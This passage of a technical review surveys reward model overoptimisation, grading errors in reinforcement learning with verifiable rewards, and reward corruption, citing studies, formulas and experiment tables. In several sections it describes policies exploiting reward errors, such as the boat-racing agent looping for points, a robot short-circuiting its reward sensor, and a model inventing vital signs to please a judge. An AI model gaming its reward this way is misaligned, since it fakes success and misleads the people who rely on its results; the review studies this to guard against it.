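Measuring this effect requires knowing the true reward, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold model's score.

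The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score under optimisation kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d × (α − β × d) for picking the best of n responses;
- d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the pressure above. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 at n = 10, peaks at 1.25 near n = 1,400, and drops to 1.16 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

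Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second formula to methods that train directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent the decline.

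Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their simplified theory, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, and more data raise it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons lifts it by 37%.

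The experiments covered that range, and the peak gold score grew roughly as the theory predicts. The trend persisted when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was looser. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so their results do not show what would happen in a full reinforcement learning run. In all these gold-model experiments, the "true" reward is another network's output, which may be easier for a network to imitate than human judgement.

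### Why the true reward can fall

Ordinary noise in the scores does not explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if true rewards and errors are independent and both follow bell curves with mean zero, then

expected true reward = observed reward × variance of true rewards / (variance of true rewards + variance of errors).

If the true reward and the error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 4. This is the optimizer's curse again, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average, so errors of this kind would never make the true reward fall as the score rises.

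In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why training on a wrong reward can raise the true return at first and later lower it. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and the expected return is a linear function on that shape. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the observed return fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true return fastest, both returns increase at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true return.

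Three responses are enough to show the turn. A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The reward model scores A at 1, B at 1.2 and C at 0. The policy starts by choosing each a third of the time and follows the steepest path:

| Stage | A | B | C | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| C is gone | 45% | 55% | 0% | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 | 0 |

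At first, training mostly moves probability from C to both A and B. When no C is left, the observed return can increase only by replacing A with B.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such reversals in thousands of small artificial tasks with randomly generated rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the true and observed rewards. The rule prevented every decline, but because it is designed for the worst case, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of task.

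Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how often extreme errors occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose a policy copies the starting policy almost always but, with probability 1/t, writes a response that the reward model overrates by at least t. This adds about 1 or more to the average observed reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence depends on how rare such responses were to begin with:

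| Error size t | Share of such responses after training | KL divergence if their starting share is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL divergence if it is e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

If the reward errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same increase in observed reward with almost no penalty by exploiting larger, rarer errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then reach any observed reward with a KL divergence near zero, while their true reward is no better than the starting policy's. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward, and this increase has no limit when true rewards have no upper bound.

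Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores, on sequences so unlikely under the language model that the KL penalty for exploiting them would far exceed the gain in reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward, as the favourable theorem requires. Putting an upper limit on the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure but not the failure in the three-response example, where the largest error was 1.2.

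### Ensembles and penalties

One remedy is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models. If half of the error variance is specific to each model and half is common to all, averaging five models removes 40% of the total, and adding more models cannot remove more than 50%. Models trained on the same labels are likely to share many errors, such as scoring long answers too highly.

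The KL penalty has limits too. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Huang and colleagues add that in some cases no strength of KL penalty achieves the best possible guarantee. They recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio of new to old probabilities, whereas the KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm.

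| Change in one response's probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 50% | 1.6 | 12 |
| From 0.0001% to 50% | 6.2 | 125,000 |

The method uses this penalty to select among N responses. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. Any such penalty also makes rare responses that are truly excellent less likely to be selected, and setting its strength well requires knowing how wrong the reward model is.

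### Errors that do no harm, or help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect of a reward error depends on the policy and on how it learns, so it is too simple to treat errors as harmful, as the results so far do. The paper analyses policy gradient training and sorts errors by whether they slow or speed up the rise of the true reward.

| Error | Effect |
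|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can settle on the bad response |
| A bad response that is more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: it can slow training |
| A wrong score is still below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless, unless the response is the best one |
| A very improbable response gets a wrong score | Nearly harmless |
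| A mediocre response that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial: it can speed training |

The last row follows from how policy gradient distributes probability. In the simplest case, the push on each response is its current probability times its advantage over the policy's average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average is −0.62, so the push is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 on the best response and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 on the mediocre one. The mediocre response gains most of the probability, and the average approaches 0.8. Learning then almost stops, because the best response's probability has fallen and its advantage has shrunk to about 0.2.

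If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average is −0.98 and only the best response scores above it, so the policy moves straight towards that response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Because the best response still has the highest score, this error changes how fast the policy learns but not which response it learns to prefer.

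The proof assumes a single prompt, a simple type of policy, exact gradients and responses that share no features. When the mediocre and best responses are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the best one, so the mediocre response need not be an obstacle.

The fourth row is compatible with the example in which a rare, overrated response took over, because the two results assume different amounts of training. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training reaches the best policy under the penalty. Shang and colleagues consider a limited training time, and their guarantee holds only below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially as that time grows. A short run of 100,000 samples will probably never produce a response with a probability of one in a million, but a response that appears 1 or 2% of the time is not rare enough to be missed. In another experiment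 by Dandapanthula and colleagues, a model wrote notes on medical consultations, and 1.6% of its notes contained three or more invented vital signs. A judge that rewarded completeness overrated these notes. After the researchers corrected the judge using eight typical notes and trained the model for 128 updates, the share was 19.8%. When the eight notes came from the wider sample, it was 1.0%. Another language model, not a physician, flagged the inventions.

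Shang and colleagues also tested their theory on partial credit, which can help when full successes are too rare to learn from. They trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success let it learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes worked. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked.

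All this makes reward models hard to evaluate. The standard test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the same response as people. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can learn much more slowly from a more accurate reward model than from a less accurate one. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score provides almost no gradient.

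Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes that are harmless according to their theory. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the resulting gains, using another reward model as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer choosing between reward models still has to train a policy with each one and have people judge the results.

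## What happens when language models are trained by graders that make mistakes?

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace a learned reward model with a program that compares the language model's final answer with an answer key or runs its code on unit tests. A response receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and an algorithm such as GRPO uses these rewards to train the model. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, made it popular. The checks take little compute, but they are sometimes wrong. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

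### How often graders are wrong

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading mistakes in *Checking the Checkers*. Programs that compare answers with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Error rates also depend heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The answer key can also be wrong.

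Unit tests more often accept wrong programs than reject correct ones, because a few tests can't cover every case. The original tests for MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of these programs proved wrong on inspection. But 61.9% of the extra tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

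Model judges vary more, as the next table shows. The first two rows are figures from Cai and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report them. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the other three graders, which are reward models whose scores they converted to pass or fail. The last column gives Youden's index, J = 1 − FP − FN.

| Grader | Task | False positives (FP) | False negatives (FN) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
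| Answer-matching program | Competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model judge | Competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

El Mansouri and colleagues created the wrong answers for their measurements by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working code. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, so the false positive rates during training could be higher than those measured.

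Average error rates also hide large differences between problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. Error rates measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end.

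### Why the sign of J decides the direction

*Rate or Fate?* analyzes GRPO when the grader's error rates are constant. For one problem, let w be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and suppose a single parameter z controls it, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

1. A correct answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the difference is J. GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The average advantage of a correct answer is therefore J/σ higher than that of a wrong one.
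2. Raising z makes wrong answers more likely. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − w for a wrong answer and −w for a correct one. Multiplying each by its answer's advantage and averaging over all the answers gives an average push on z of −w × (1 − w) × J/σ.
3. A small change in z changes w by w × (1 − w) times as much.

With η for the step size, the result is

change in w per update = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)².

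Every factor after the minus sign except J is positive when w is between 0 and 1. The share of wrong answers therefore shrinks if J is positive, stays the same on average if J is zero, and grows if J is negative.

For example, suppose half of the answers are wrong and the grader has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. J is 0.7 and σ hardly changes, so the model learns at about 70% of the speed it would with a perfect grader. As long as J is positive, the formula leads to the same end point, with no wrong answers left, which is what "rate, not fate" in the title refers to. The exception is a problem the model never solves. In that case w is 1 and the change is zero even with a perfect grader, because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

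The derivation assumes large groups, small steps and errors that depend only on whether the answer is correct. It also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

### A test on programming problems

To test the prediction, *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the experiment randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts with fixed probabilities. Training lasted two passes through the data, or 1,410 updates, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

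| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed near J = 0, as predicted. The experiment could not test whether noisy training eventually catches up, because it stopped after two passes. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the formula suggests, given how slowly the model improved at J = 0.3. One possible cause is that the training software gave a reward of 0 to any answer over the length limit. If the failing model wrote longer answers, this would have pushed J down further.

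At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. *Rate or Fate?* connects this to the last phase of training, but its formula implies that false negatives do more damage in that phase. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the training time when there are false negatives, and to the square of the training time when there are none.

The factor σ is a better explanation. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time. A grader that rejects 70% of correct answers accepts only 3% of all answers, so σ is 0.17, and dividing by it magnifies the rare rewards. A grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers accepts 73% of all answers, so σ is 0.44. In large groups, the model then learns at 53% of full speed with the first grader and 20% with the second. In groups of eight, the speeds are 33% and 26%, because the first grader often rejects every answer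 and leaves nothing to compare. On problems that the model solves 90% of the time, false negatives slow learning more than false positives do. False positives should therefore be the more harmful error mainly on hard problems, and this model solved only one problem in eight at the start of training.

### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that some kinds of noise do very little harm. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, sampling a group of 16 programs for each problem, and tested it on 90 other problems. A program's reward was the share of three unit tests that it passed. Each time a problem came up, they flipped every test result for its group with a given probability.

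Without flips, the model scored 89.0 out of 100, averaged over two late evaluations. This average fell by less than 1 point with 5% to 20% of groups flipped, by 1.4 points at 25%, and by 2.0 points at 30%. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the true drops could be larger. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score in each run was on average 8 points lower at 40% than without flips, and 30 points lower at 50%.

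Even at 50%, where J is zero, the model improved on its starting score of 48.7. The experiment never flipped a separate penalty for answers without a code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

The same flip rate does more harm when it affects answers one at a time. The next table gives final scores with 10% noise, though many settings had only one or two runs.

| What the noise flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
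|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for a whole group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test, for a whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All results for one program | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test result for one program | 85.2 | 86.4 |

GRPO compares answers only with others in the same group. If the grader flips all the rewards in a group, each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign. If the grader flips each group with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so when p is 10% the model still learns at 80% of full speed.

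Flipping verdicts separately scrambles the order within the group and changes the standard deviation. If 16 programs all fail, their rewards are all 0 and GRPO learns nothing from them. This remains true if a whole-group flip turns every reward into 1. But if each verdict flips separately with probability 0.1, there is an 81% chance of at least one false success. A single false success has an advantage of 3.9, so GRPO strongly reinforces a program that doesn't work.

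The larger standard deviation also weakens the useful signal. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, flipping each grade independently with 10% probability makes the average update in a large group half as large as it would be with correct grades. Flipping all the grades in a group together with the same probability makes it only a fifth smaller.

Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but this comparison can't show which kind of error is worse. One random decision could turn all of a group's failures into passes, and another could turn all its passes into failures. If only one of these changes happened, all the rewards were equal and the group had no effect. If both happened, every advantage changed sign. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

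All this noise was redrawn at random, while real graders tend to repeat their mistakes. When a language model with 30 billion parameters graded the policy by predicting test results, the policy's best score was 87.1, compared with 90.0 for accurate tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 70.4 and fell to 65.2 by the end of training, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The experiment used one training run per judge.

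### Cheap graders for open-ended tasks

For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked how much the choice of judge matters. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with up to 12 judges, and three expensive frontier models scored the results.

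Judges that agreed more with the frontier models did not always produce better policies. On one set of medical questions, a policy trained with GPT oss 20B as the judge scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the frontier models. A policy trained with Gemma 4 26B, which is far cheaper than Grok, scored 0.45. This may be partly because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. A judge that marks every answer equally harshly disagrees with the reference but produces the same advantages.

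Gemma 4 26B, averaged over the three fields, came within 1 point (0.01) of the best judge in each comparison, and its estimated grading cost was 98.8% lower than the frontier models'. Picking the cheapest judge that passed an accuracy threshold saved 99.7% and left an average gap of 2.7 points, but the gap reached 6.2 points on one set of questions. Plesner and colleagues made both choices after seeing the results. They did not train a policy with a frontier judge, so their results don't show how much better an expensive grader would have been.

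Training with a very weak judge can make a model worse. The smallest policy ended well below its starting score after training with LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the frontier models. Closer agreement did not always prevent a decline. Qwen3 8B fell below its starting score when it served as its own judge, although it agreed with the frontier models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on the harder medical questions.

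### Why other experiments found large losses

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at rates similar to those in the experiments above, but several of their models lost far more accuracy. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH).

| Model and task | No flips | 10% FP, 20% FN (J = 0.7) | 30% FP, 40% FN (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
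| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

The type of noise is part of the explanation. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each answer separately, in groups of only five. The amount of training also matters. If noise halves the speed of learning, a model needs about twice as many updates to reach the same accuracy, so it ends up less accurate when the number of updates is fixed. El Mansouri and colleagues used 10 passes through the data, while the experiments with whole-group flips used about 33.

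Gupta and Joshi also point to regularisation, meaning limits on how far training can move the model. With a KL penalty, flips lower the success rate at which training settles, however long it lasts. According to El Mansouri and colleagues' theory, this rate is the value of p that satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × e^(−J/(cσ))),

where p₀ is the starting success rate, c is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards at p. With p₀ = 0.2 and c = 1, a perfect grader leads to 68% and the grader with J = 0.7 to 50%. But their experiments used c = 0.01, for which the formula gives practically 100% at every noise level in the table. The formula assumes that training finds the best policy for each problem separately, so it may understate the effect, but the penalty probably explains little of these losses.

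A lack of clipping may explain more. GRPO normally clips updates to limit how far each one can change a token's probability, but El Mansouri and colleagues removed this limit. In a short follow-up with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the standard limit raised accuracy under flipped rewards by about 6 to 7 points. The follow-up had no run with correct rewards, so it doesn't show whether clipping protects against noise or improves training regardless of noise.

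Answer keys that are consistently wrong cause a different problem. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers the model had given. This lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. On a problem with a wrong key, the grader rejects every correct answer, so FN is 1. If 30% of the model's answers match the wrong key, FP is 0.3 and J is −0.3. Training then pushes the model towards that wrong answer every time the problem comes up, even if J is well above zero across the whole dataset. If the model never gives that answer, FP and J are both 0, and the problem only wastes computation.

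Some results remain unexplained. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although J was 0.4. Noise can also damage abilities that the training task doesn't measure. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a separate science test fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with uncorrected noise.

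### Correcting the gradient

GRPO cancels the simple correction for known error rates, (observed reward − FP)/J, because it recentres and rescales the rewards within each group. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore keep the corrected rewards but divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. They obtain it from

true variance ≈ variance of corrected rewards − [m × FN × (1 − FN) + (1 − m) × FP × (1 − FP)] / J²,

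where m is the mean corrected reward. The subtracted term is the variance that the flips add. Suppose half of the answers are correct, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. The corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505, of which the flips account for 0.255. This leaves 0.25, the variance of a fair yes-or-no reward.

A variant called Dr. GRPO never divides by the standard deviation, so the simple correction is enough. When this variant was tested with artificially flipped rewards, the correction raised accuracy in all 16 settings, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. With real reward models, it raised accuracy on school mathematics by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

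Chance may explain some of the smaller gains, because each result comes from a single run. In one comparison using standard GRPO, the model scored 76.5% without correction and 72.8% with the simple correction. GRPO cancels that correction, so the two methods should make the same updates, and the 3.7-point gap gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. Most of the gains with real reward models were smaller than this.

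The correction's effect in Dr. GRPO is also unclear. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all problems, so dividing by J scales every difference between rewards by the same factor. The updates made by their optimiser, AdamW, depend little on the overall size of the gradient, so the main remaining effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, which a developer could also do directly.

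Cai and colleagues propose two corrections, which they apply after GRPO's normalisation so that it can't cancel them. One needs both error rates and becomes very noisy when J is small. The other needs only the false negative rate. To see how this is possible, give every accepted answer a weight of FN and every rejected answer a weight of FN − 1:

- average weight of a correct answer = (1 − FN) × FN + FN × (FN − 1) = 0
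- average weight of a wrong answer = FP × FN + (1 − FP) × (FN − 1) = −J

On average, the update leaves correct answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely. The false positive rate affects only the size of the update. To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the grader rejected correct answers because of their format. With real graders, the gains over an answer-matching program were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

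The same kind of correction can help agents that operate a computer. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, had a vision-language model judge from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. They measured the judge's error rates on separate tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux. Training with corrected rewards raised the success rate by 12.6 percentage points on average, 5.1 points more than training with the raw verdicts. The constant matters here because episodes differ in length and later rewards count for less, so uncorrected false positives reward early failures more than late ones.

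All these methods assume that the error rates don't depend on the particular answer. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong answer keys, Cai and colleagues' second correction failed even when it used the true error rates. An average error rate doesn't identify the problems where J is negative. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the keys. Nobody has tested these corrections on errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

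### The dispute over random rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. J is zero when rewards are random, so the model should not have improved on average. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition, and that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

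Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping. GRPO stops reinforcing a token once an update has raised its probability by about 20%, and stops suppressing it after a similar fall. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, so clipping can limit decreases in its probability but not increases. Random rewards could therefore strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which happens to help it solve mathematics problems.

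The second explanation is contamination, meaning the test problems were in the model's original training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Training with random rewards might then help the model recall answers it has already seen. On a new test that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

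Peter Chen and colleagues favour the third explanation, the strength of the model. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they found gains in models outside the Qwen family. In their account, a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so the training does less damage and is more likely to improve the model.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that none of the three is sufficient. Random rewards also improved OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorised. The researchers then trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's general training and the other from shortly afterwards, when training on more specialised material had begun. Over 16 runs, the later version gained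 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

The result also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. They conclude that random training can bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't use reliably. Their highest scores exaggerate the typical effect, because random rewards change the model differently in each run. In one set of 16 runs, the best reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

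The dispute affects how to interpret most experiments on faulty graders. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also train with random rewards for comparison. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

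## What if the policy learns to trigger the errors, and would the rewards show it?

Random grading errors occur whatever the policy does. An exploitable error depends on something the policy controls, so the policy can raise its observed reward by producing the error more often. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark found an example in 2016 when they trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. This scored about 20% more than a winning strategy, although the agent lost every race.

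Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a general model of such problems. It is an ordinary MDP with a corruption function C_s for each state s, which turns the true reward there into the observed one:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

C_s leaves the reward unchanged where the sensors work. If a house robot can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, C_s turns every true reward in the shower into 1, the maximum. The agent sees only the observed rewards, although its regret is calculated from the true ones.

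### Why no agent can solve the general problem

If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each possible world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

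Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.5 for baking cakes. In one world, the shower is truly worth 0 and baking is worth 1. In another, the values are reversed. A robot that spends a fraction f of its time in the shower and the rest baking loses f per step in the first world and 1 − f in the second. The larger of these losses is at least 0.5, and the worst policy loses 1, so in the worst case the robot can do no better than toss a coin to choose between the shower and baking.

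This theorem allows every state to be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied much easier worlds as well. In these, only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common (for example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more). Even in these worlds, two corrupt states are enough to cause nearly the highest possible regret.

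If 100 states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, an agent that maximises observed reward will explore them and settle in the state that shows 1. But the same observations fit a world in which that state is truly worth 0.01, the state that shows 0.01 is truly worth 1, and all the other readings are correct. In that world the agent loses 0.99 per step forever, while picking states at random would lose about half as much on average. The agent does worse than chance because it seeks out the one state whose observed reward is too high.

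A more cautious agent could treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and maximise its best guess of the true reward. The theorem also applies to this agent, for almost any prior. After seeing all the observed rewards, the agent prefers some state, but that state is among the worst in some possible world with the same observations.

### Two remedies and their assumptions

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it gets no evidence against a state that inflates its own reward. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q states distort what the agent observes, and it can check each state's reward from more than 2q states, it can recover every true reward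 by majority vote. With one such distorting state, checks from three different states are enough. A single check from a state known to be safe also works.

This remedy works only if the distortion depends on where the agent is when it asks. A person who misjudges showers will give the same wrong answer whichever room the agent asks from. Asking several language model judges has a similar weakness, because their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about two independent votes.

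The second remedy, quantilisation, comes from Jessica Taylor and requires no extra feedback. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least δ, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of them is corrupt, and rewards are as plentiful as before. With δ = 0.968, at least 32 states qualify, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time. Its average true reward is at least 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

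Quantilisation works only if good options far outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and goal tiles worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A quantiliser with δ = 0.8 had the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With a single goal tile, the quantiliser's true reward fell to 0.05. The version for tasks where the agent must keep moving is impractical because it has to estimate the value of every policy.

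### Planted errors in an arithmetic grader

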